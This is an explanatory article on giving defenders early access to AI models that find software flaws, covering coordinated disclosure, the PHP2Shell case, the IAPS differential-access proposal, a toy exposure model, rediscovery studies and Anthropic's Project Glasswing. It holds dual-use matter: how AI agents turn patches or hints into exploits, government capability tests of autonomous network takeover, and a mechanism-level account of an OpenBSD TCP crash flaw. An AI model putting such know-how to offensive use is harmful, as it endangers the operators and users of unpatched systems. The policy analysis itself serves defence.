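# Early access to AI models for defenders, and threat-information sharing between AI developers and critical sectors

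## Software flaws, threat intelligence and early access for defenders

Defender-first access means giving the people who protect computer systems an AI capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. AI developers began doing this on a large scale in 2026, once their models could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them with little human help. Around the same time, they joined the software makers, governments and organisations dependent on both that already shared warnings about flaws and attackers.

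Early access is intended to give defenders time to use a capability before attackers obtain a comparable one. How much that time helps depends on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it. Much of the work that follows is slow, and people still do much of it.

### The life of a vulnerability

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. An exploit is a working method or program for doing so. The accepted way to handle a newly found vulnerability is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports it privately to the maker and publishes it only after allowing time for a fix.

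*An Overview of the Coordination Process*, by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the ideal case. The maker checks and acknowledges the finder's report, the two agree on a publication date, and the finder may test the fix. The maker may also share the patch privately with companies that build on the product. Both sides publish an advisory on the agreed date. A CVE record, the standard numbered public entry for a single disclosed vulnerability, usually follows quickly. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as a severity score.

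A flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, went through all of this in 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-109618, is one of a pair known as PHP2Shell. If a request pushed PHP to its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker without an account could use this to run their own code.

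According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could show a concrete way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. A small security team that decided by consensus worked on it on and off for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's upkeep, calls the delay "a structural failure".

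On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority and took ten weeks. Distributors, the companies that package PHP for their customers, received the patch in advance so that those customers could update immediately. On October 21, the PHP project released four repaired versions and published the details.

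Installation came last and was up to whoever ran each server. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to confirm that it was installed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that 5.1 million internet addresses were running PHP. At least 758,000 of them showed versions that the PHP project no longer patches, and only 85,000 showed the newest releases available before the emergency patches. These figures measure PHP use, and many of the servers may not have been open to attack. But the network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

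### Where attackers get ahead

An attacker who finds a flaw before the software's maker learns of it can exploit it before a patch exists. A vulnerability that attackers already use when it becomes public is called a zero-day. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures for the average time from patch to first exploitation, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, meaning that exploitation came before the patch. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they do not imply that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its patch. Even after defenders catch a zero-day in use, a patch takes a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 to arrive, according to figures cited by the economist Mosk (2026) in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

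Attackers can also learn of a flaw during the embargo, the agreed silence while the maker prepares a fix. CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the flaw independently and each additional participant could leak it. The PHP embargo was long and involved many participants. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Calif had published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted it. According to the Foundation, the distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix early the next day, ahead of the agreed time, so an attacker could "study the fix in binary form" while other PHP users waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day.

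Attempts to exploit the flaw began even before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the CVE numbers surfaced. Either another party had found the flaw independently or information about it had already leaked less publicly.

A small hint about an undisclosed flaw can be enough for an AI agent to build an exploit. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw that an AI model had found. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he then set his own AI agent on the code with only a hint to look at how it handled file paths, and the agent built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute. About ten minutes after he posted the fix publicly for review, his web server's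 logs showed probes for the same kind of weakness. Automated scanners try such patterns constantly, so one server's logs are weak evidence that anybody had read the fix. The exploit is stronger evidence of how little information an attacker needs. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a comment by the programmer Simon Willison that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes.

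A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. They then have to work out which input reaches the flawed code and turn it into an exploit. This method is old and works on compiled programs whose source code is secret, but *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that it used to require expertise and often days or weeks of analysis. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in November that Google had uncovered an AI framework built for this purpose.

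There is often ample time for such study. *PoCEvolve*, a July 2026 study, examined 26,803 CVEs with public patches on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that for 97.1% of them the fix was committed before the CVE appeared, by a median of 18 days. Open-source projects work in public, so anyone watching the code could see the fix before most users knew they needed it. Distributing a fix adds further delay. Fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers, often take dozens of days to reach the versions that people run, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026).

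A lead for attackers does not always result in damage. Mass attack activity against PHP began shortly after the patches came out, but nine days later Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that a wave of website hacks had largely not happened.

### One capability, two uses

The ability to find software flaws is dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. Mosk describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, finds them. A user points the model at a program and gives it a brief instruction. The model then studies the code, tests possible weak points and produces a report that includes a working exploit, which would also be useful to an attacker.

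The PHP case suggests that defenders would lose out if an AI developer kept the finding but dropped the exploit. PHP's developers had known of the memory fault for two years, and proof that somebody could use it ended the debate about fixing it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaw before attackers did. The known dates support that for the working exploit, but a human had seen the underlying fault first. Exploits also help maintainers sort real reports from bad ones. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated a known flaw or could not be reproduced.

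A developer cannot easily leave out a model's ability to attack software, because a model without it would probably be worse at programming. Mosk writes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, and that the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

Attackers and defenders differ mainly in what they must do after finding a flaw. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender needs a fix that breaks nothing else and must then install it on every affected machine. But the defender also designs the system under attack and can monitor what happens inside it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines how AI might change each of nine arguments for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage, and concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field.

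### What a developer can control

A developer can avoid giving attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day in several ways. The oldest is to delay the release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and published larger and larger versions over about nine months.

The developer can also choose who uses the model, and can set different safeguards for different users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a selected group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and did not release it generally. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get from a model. Mosk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk cyber uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to security professionals they have vetted.

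Finally, the developer can keep the model to itself and share only the model's output, as OpenAI did when it sent its own findings to PHP's maintainers. The recipient of a report about PHP cannot use it to search a bank's software for flaws, which someone with direct access to the model could at least try to do.

All of this works only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. One developer cannot set another's release date, and once a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can be downloaded, its developer can no longer control who uses it or enforce its safeguards.

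### What a hospital could receive

A hospital that keeps its patient records in OpenEMR, a free PHP program that more than 100,000 medical providers use, could receive four quite different things.

Access to the model itself would let the hospital examine systems that nobody else will check, such as the in-house scripts that transfer laboratory results into patient records. The hospital would need staff who can judge the model's answers and fix the flaws they find. It would also have to protect its login, because anyone who stole it could use the model against other targets.

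The hospital could instead benefit from a model's outputs, which include analyses and proposed fixes as well as lists of flaws. In mid-December 2025, the security firm AISLE began running its AI analyser on OpenEMR's code. It started reporting flaws in mid-January 2026 and drafted a fix for each of the 38 that received CVE numbers. OpenEMR's maintainers shipped most of the fixes in version 8.0.0 on February 11, about four weeks after the first report. This account comes from AISLE, which sells the analyser, but SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* gives the same number of CVEs. No hospital had to run the analyser, because its outputs went to the maintainers, who could change the program for every user at once.

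A hospital usually learns about a single flaw from a public notice. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25927* describes one of the flaws AISLE found, which let a logged-in user read or change the annotations on any patient's medical images by trying one document number after another. Version 8.0.0 fixes it. To act on the notice, the hospital only needs to know which version it runs and upgrade. Telling hospitals before a fix exists would help them less, because they could perhaps switch off the image viewer, but a leak from any one of them would expose all the others.

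Threat intelligence describes who attackers are, how they work and what traces they leave. A trace that others can search for, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, is called an indicator. The security firm OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists nine addresses behind the first attempts OffSeq saw, and a "p2shell" label that one attack tool wrote into its requests. A hospital could block the addresses and search its logs for the label that afternoon, even if it had not yet installed the patch. Attackers can easily change both, so indicators like these quickly become less useful. Hospitals often get indicators through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one sector.

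### Who owns and defends critical infrastructure

Hospitals are part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger public health, safety, the economy or national security. The United States recognizes sixteen such sectors, including water, chemicals, nuclear facilities and transport. Lohn writes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of this infrastructure, and the national government comparatively little. Private companies and charities also own a large share, including most American hospitals.

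A system's owner is rarely its only defender. Software makers write the patches, contractors may watch the network, and national governments issue warnings and sometimes disrupt attackers directly. A major bank or technology firm can add its own security team working around the clock. Lohn points out that smaller organisations can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders.

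## The 2025 proposal for differential access

In May 2025, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Asymmetry by Design*, a plan for giving defenders early access to AI models on a large scale. AI developers began doing so about a year later. The report introduced the term differential access, which means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

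Ee and colleagues thought that when a model turned out to be good at hacking, its developer would consider how criminals might misuse it but neglect to ask which defenders could use it safely. Withholding the model from everyone is also dangerous, because a hostile state might build or steal a similar one. Defenders would then face attacks without a comparable tool, a situation their report calls an "offensive overhang".

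### From open release to near-total restriction

The proposal offers three approaches. A later IAPS memo by Christopher Covino and Ee, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, matches each to a level of risk.

Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities, such as those that freely downloadable models already have. The developer opens the model to everyone, or encourages particular defenders to use it by offering discounts, technical help or early trials. Oversight is weak, so attackers can use the model too.

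Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities and sorts users into tiers. In the report's example, makers of operating systems and security products get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security vendors and independent researchers can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a version that blocks dual-use requests. Vetting and monitoring users takes work and may delay access for legitimate defenders.

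Deny by Default is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as a model that would let a small criminal group carry out attacks as sophisticated as a state's. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. The developer can still help others by running the model itself, for example to simulate a state's attack on a company and report the weaknesses it finds. This approach limits misuse the most, but it leaves more defenders unprepared if an attacker gets a similar model.

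### What the developer has to do

To choose between these approaches, the developer first assesses the model's capabilities, then sets a goal and selects from the available defenders. Once it has chosen an approach, it works out the organisational arrangements and technical controls.

Ee and colleagues suggest a scale from the UK AI Security Institute for the assessment, running from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. Skill is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on what an attack costs and how well its targets defend themselves. The score can also go out of date, because other companies can add tools that make a released model far more capable.

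The goal has to be narrow enough to identify who should get access. "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" could justify admitting almost any programmer. An AI developer that wants to fix flaws in existing libraries would look for security researchers, while one that wants to prevent flaws in new code would look for the people writing it.

The report ranks defenders by criticality, meaning how much depends on them, and maturity, meaning how securely and readily they can use the model. Apple and Microsoft score high on both. Many power companies are just as critical but have old control systems and few AI specialists. The report gives both groups top priority, ahead of independent researchers. It also recommends minimum security standards for anyone who receives advanced capabilities, which many of the less mature critical organisations would presumably fail to meet. To get around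 this, Ee and colleagues propose equipping the companies that build, install and monitor the power companies' systems.

The developer then enforces the choice with technical controls. It verifies users' identities, filters dual-use requests from unauthorised users and logs what authorised users do. The logs can be sensitive, because a defender's requests can reveal its customers' data or the weak points in its network. The report suggests that developers could adopt a shared rule on timing, such as a 90-day window in which major software makers could search their own products.

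Parts of the proposal resemble what developers later did. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that their 2025 report proposed small coalitions of AI developers with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But the 2025 report gave little guidance on which attacks to prepare for. It left that to future research, and acknowledged that any particular level of restriction is hard to justify without such research.

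### Access without capacity

The original report warned that a model alone would do little for understaffed organisations. In their memo, Covino and Ee therefore asked governments to test models' cyber capabilities, fund defensive research, write technical guidance, reward developers that support important defenders, and use grants and training to help those defenders adopt the tools.

By 2026, AI developers were running access programmes. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the IAPS researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call access "only the starting point" and argue that these programmes concentrate on finding flaws, while many operators struggle to fix the ones they already know about. The models are also expensive: Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The programmes' partners mostly work on commercial and open-source software,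 which leaves out programs that the US government wrote for itself. Only the government can repair those, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want it to run a parallel effort.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose how to use the head start. Governments would first decide whom to help, starting with services such as water and power and with software that many sectors share. Developers, security firms and operators would then turn the models into tools for particular settings and test them on digital copies of real control systems. UPGRADE, a US programme, already does something similar for hospitals, with more than $40 million to build tools that find and patch flaws automatically. Finally, engineers would work alongside operators who can't install the tools themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon expect all this to cost far less than the cybercrime it prevents, but they give no budget.

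### The premises of the head-start argument

The case for early access depends on four premises: attackers lack the capability for a time, defenders use that time, the resulting fixes reach users, and little leaks out along the way.

Defenders' head start may be short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that OpenAI released a model that scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests within weeks of Mythos's announcement, and they cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about eight months. A developer's commercial plans may also shorten the head start. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models, on June 9, two months after the restricted launch.

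Supporters can reply that a restriction can be useful without delaying everyone. It might delay a state with its own AI laboratories by a few weeks and a criminal gang by most of a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of holding back open-weight models, recommends naming each affected group and listing the substitutes it could use. A hospital that mainly fears ransomware gangs would then care more about how long those gangs have to wait than about how far behind Chinese laboratories are.

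Defenders may not use the time well. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says they must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. This is hard for critical sectors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the lack of standard methods for assuring the quality of AI tools slows adoption wherever reliability is essential, while attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails.

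There is some evidence that AI does not inherently favour the attacker. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where they had to break into opponents' systems while protecting their own. When a defence counted only if the agent also kept its services running, success rates in defence and attack did not differ by a statistically significant amount. But agents in a contest can change their systems without waiting for anyone's approval, so the result is little guide to whether a hospital would keep up. A better reply is that, as with OpenEMR, a few organisations can use the model on everyone else's behalf.

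That reply depends on giving access to the right few. Jaya Baloo of AISLE argues in *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (Help Net Security) that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. AISLE has a commercial stake, but *Asymmetry by Design* lists the same drawback.

Getting fixes to users is probably the step most likely to fail, because customers have to test each patch before they install it. A faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports in 2024, which helps explain why administrators hesitate. Hospitals and utilities also have to keep their systems running all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would have them fix the flaws attackers are most likely to use and find other protections where patching is impractical. Software makers can avoid the problem in new products by running the model on them before release, when no customer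 has a copy to update.

Each new partner increases the risk of a leak by adding another login that attackers could steal. The developer can reduce this risk by admitting fewer partners or by sharing only the model's findings, but either choice limits what defenders can do with the model.

### A model of exposure

A small model shows how much depends on installing the fixes. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

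Suppose some widely used software contains N flaws. Without a programme, attackers would find a share *a* of them, so N*a* flaws are exposed. This share must include the flaws attackers would find after getting a comparable model, because defenders are trying to find those flaws first.

With early access, defenders find a share *d* of the flaws. A share *u* of those gets fixed and installed, which removes the danger. For the rest, a fix is public but users have not installed it, and attackers who study the fix find a share *b* of these flaws. The flaws that defenders missed are as exposed as before. The total exposure is now:

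N[(1 − *d*)*a* + *d*(1 − *u*)*b*]

Early access helps if this total is smaller than N*a*. Subtracting the flaws that defenders missed from both sides and dividing by N*d* leaves (1 − *u*)*b* < *a*, which is the same as:

*u* > 1 − *a*/*b*

Take 1,000 flaws, with *d* = 0.6, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8. Without the programme, 400 flaws are exposed. With it, the result depends on *u*:

| Share fixed and installed (*u*) | Exposed among flaws defenders missed | Exposed through uninstalled fixes | Total |
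|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 384 | 544 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 96 | 256 |

The programme breaks even when users install half of the fixes, and does harm when they install fewer. The share of flaws that defenders find does not change this threshold, but a higher share makes the benefit or harm larger. When users install 20% of the fixes (*u* = 0.2), a better model that finds 90% of the flaws instead of 60% raises exposure from 544 to 616.

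Attackers' own abilities can lower or raise the share of fixes that users must install for early access to help. If attackers would find 60% of the flaws unaided, that share is a quarter. But if AI also lets them exploit every flaw whose fix hasn't been installed, so that *b* rises to 1, the share is 40%.

The model gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a catastrophic one, and a day of exposure the same weight as a year. It also treats each flaw as fixed either everywhere or nowhere, and attackers as having time to exploit every flaw they find. In practice, attackers choose which flaws to exploit, and Mosk found no evidence that they exploited the extra flaws disclosed by companies with access to Mythos.

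Exposure also doesn't always lead to a successful attack. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers usually need several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice them. And many attacks don't need a software flaw. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five cases of attacks on critical infrastructure and attributes all of them mainly to poor configuration. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, the weakness was a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity, which no patch would have fixed.

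The break-even point also depends on a simplifying assumption that attackers are equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not defenders have found it. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, *a* should be higher for the flaws that defenders fix, and early access looks better.

### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Researchers were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked what someone who discovers a flaw should do if the only aim is to reduce the cost of attacks. Reporting it leads to a public fix, and attackers then go after everyone who hasn't installed it, at a cost C_pub. Staying silent costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and the same C_pub follows. If p_r is the probability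 of that rediscovery, reporting pays only when:

p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The exposure model has the same structure, except that *a* replaces p_r and (1 − *u*)*b* replaces the cost of going public. If the secret attacks did as much damage as the public ones, the chance of rediscovery would have to be above one half.

Rescorla thought it was far lower. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer in a program as it ages. Data on 1,391 flaws showed only weak evidence of this. On the most favourable reading, half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. With so many flaws left, two people would seldom find the same one, and attackers would mostly learn from a report about flaws they would otherwise have missed.

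Rescorla concluded that the effort might be better spent on recovering from attacks and installing patches automatically. But the argument was mainly about the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and Rescorla allowed that research into automatic discovery could be worthwhile.

In a mailing-list exchange that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to the assumption that people find flaws more or less at random, saying that experience suggested the opposite. Rescorla agreed that rediscovery needed more study. Ozment studied it a year later in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of these, or 7.7%, at least two people had independently reported the flaw before the patch came out. This probably undercounts rediscovery, since Microsoft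 usually took less than three months to produce a patch and may not have credited every finder.

Later estimates vary widely. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. The research organisation RAND found a much lower rate in a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would find and publish one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days.

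Part of the difference may come from who was looking for flaws. Flashpoint quotes RAND's suggestion that people who build exploits in private look for different flaws than people who plan to report what they find. If so, early access would help less, because defenders could fix many flaws and still miss the ones attackers care about. RAND's collection was also small, and its figure counts only flaws that became public, so it would miss any that an attacker found and kept secret.

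At these rates, early access seems to require that users install most fixes. With *b* still at 0.8, they would have to install 93% at RAND's one-year rate, 84% at the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found, and 73% at their rate for Android. But these studies cover limited periods and mostly count rediscovery by researchers rather than attackers. The required share depends just as much on *b*. If attackers used only a fifth of the flaws that uninstalled fixes reveal, the 84% would drop to 37%.

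A report can also be less valuable if another researcher would soon have found the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that a report's value depends on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. If a researcher without early access to an AI model would have reported the flaw a week later, early access gave defenders one extra week.

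All of these rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. Ozment listed reasons why different people find the same flaw, and the first was that they use similar tools. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws than people did. That would raise *a* and strengthen the case for letting defenders search first, provided that users install the fixes.

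## Project Glasswing: a restricted model for selected organisations

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and instead gave access to selected defenders so that they could search for flaws first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners that would use the model for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

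Some partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model's existence was already public because Anthropic had accidentally published a draft blog post about it in March. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also briefed senior US officials before the launch, including at CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

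### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the primary reasons Anthropic restricted its release, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join those components into a complete attack.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit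 by morning. A general release of the model could have given novices a skill that normally takes years to learn.

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon, since the skill had come from general progress in coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues think such models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did (fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash). But they think attackers might gain more in the short term if AI developers release their models carelessly. Anthropic also had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable Opus model first.

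A warning that a product is too dangerous to sell can also be good advertising, and Platformer notes that critics often accuse AI companies of using warnings this way. Outside tests of the model are therefore useful.

### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025.

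Each exercise tests a single skill, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

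It did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. AISI later tested a newer version, which The Decoder reports also went to partners. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

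These results support Anthropic's caution, but only for weak targets. The testers gave the model initial access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether well-defended ones would withstand an attack. Many hospitals and utilities probably have small, poorly defended networks, and Anthropic has acknowledged that healthcare, power and water were not well represented among its first partners.

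### The terms of access

Partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and run simulated attacks.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF programmes, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

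The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. In the exposure model above, credits mainly raise the share of flaws that defenders find, although partners can also use them to write fixes. The donations went more directly to the people who handle the resulting reports, and their work helps determine whether the programme reduces exposure.

Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It mentioned no security conditions for partners in its April announcement. In June it wrote that each new organisation would have to meet its "security requirements" before getting access, and in August it referred to strict security controls, but it did not describe them in either announcement. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well partners protected the model, or whether a small utility could have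 qualified.

### From a scan to a bug report

Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers searched open-source projects for flaws. A partner can follow much the same steps with its own code. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model then rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.

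Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file so that they don't all report the same flaw. They start with the highest-rated files. Each copy either reports that it found nothing or supplies an exploit with instructions for reproducing the flaw. Another copy then judges whether the flaw is real and important.

Security contractors hired by Anthropic check the results before anything goes to a maintainer. In 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed by April, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

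One flaw found this way had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, a basic protocol for sending data over the internet. Under TCP, the sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver replies with the ranges that have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, which are ranges it has sent but the receiver hasn't confirmed. A reply can fill a hole, which OpenBSD then deletes from the list, and can also reveal a new one, which OpenBSD adds to the end.

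OpenBSD checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible, but forgot to check the start. This was usually harmless. But if a single reply deleted the only hole on the list and also revealed a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed. To cause this, the start of the range, *s*, had to meet two conditions:

*s* ≤ *h* and *s* > *m*

Here *h* is the start of the hole and *m* is the highest byte confirmed so far. A hole starts below the highest confirmed byte, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions.

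TCP's sequence numbers, however, have 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. This works only when the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart. Because OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, an attacker could choose an *s* about 2³¹ away from the real numbers. Both subtractions then overflowed, and *s* counted as both below the hole and above the highest confirmed byte. This let anyone who could connect to the machine crash it repeatedly.

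Anthropic reported the flaw and OpenBSD's maintainers fixed it. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. At this price, $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 similar searches.

A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can skip the private report and start fixing it. By June, many partners were using the model to write patches and to check new code before release.

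### Expansion, Mythos 5 and the October merger

At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic on national security grounds not to widen access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations on June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are in more than 15 countries and work in sectors including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

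Many of the new partners were companies or non-profits whose software other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water utility could never affect that many, but an attack on the maker of its control software might. Giving access to suppliers resembles the 2025 proposal to equip the companies that build and maintain operators' systems, and it leaves the operators dependent on those companies.

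Anthropic also planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, because checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. It wanted to release models of this class to everyone, but wrote that it lacked safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. When it released Fable 5 to the public a week later, it blocked all dual-use cyber work.

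Partners later received Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The programme also depended on the US government. According to Anthropic, officials at one point used export controls to order a complete halt in access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

On August 21, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's findings to many more organisations without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes but could not ask the model for an exploit. Security companies were starting to build Mythos 5 into their own products in a similar way. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

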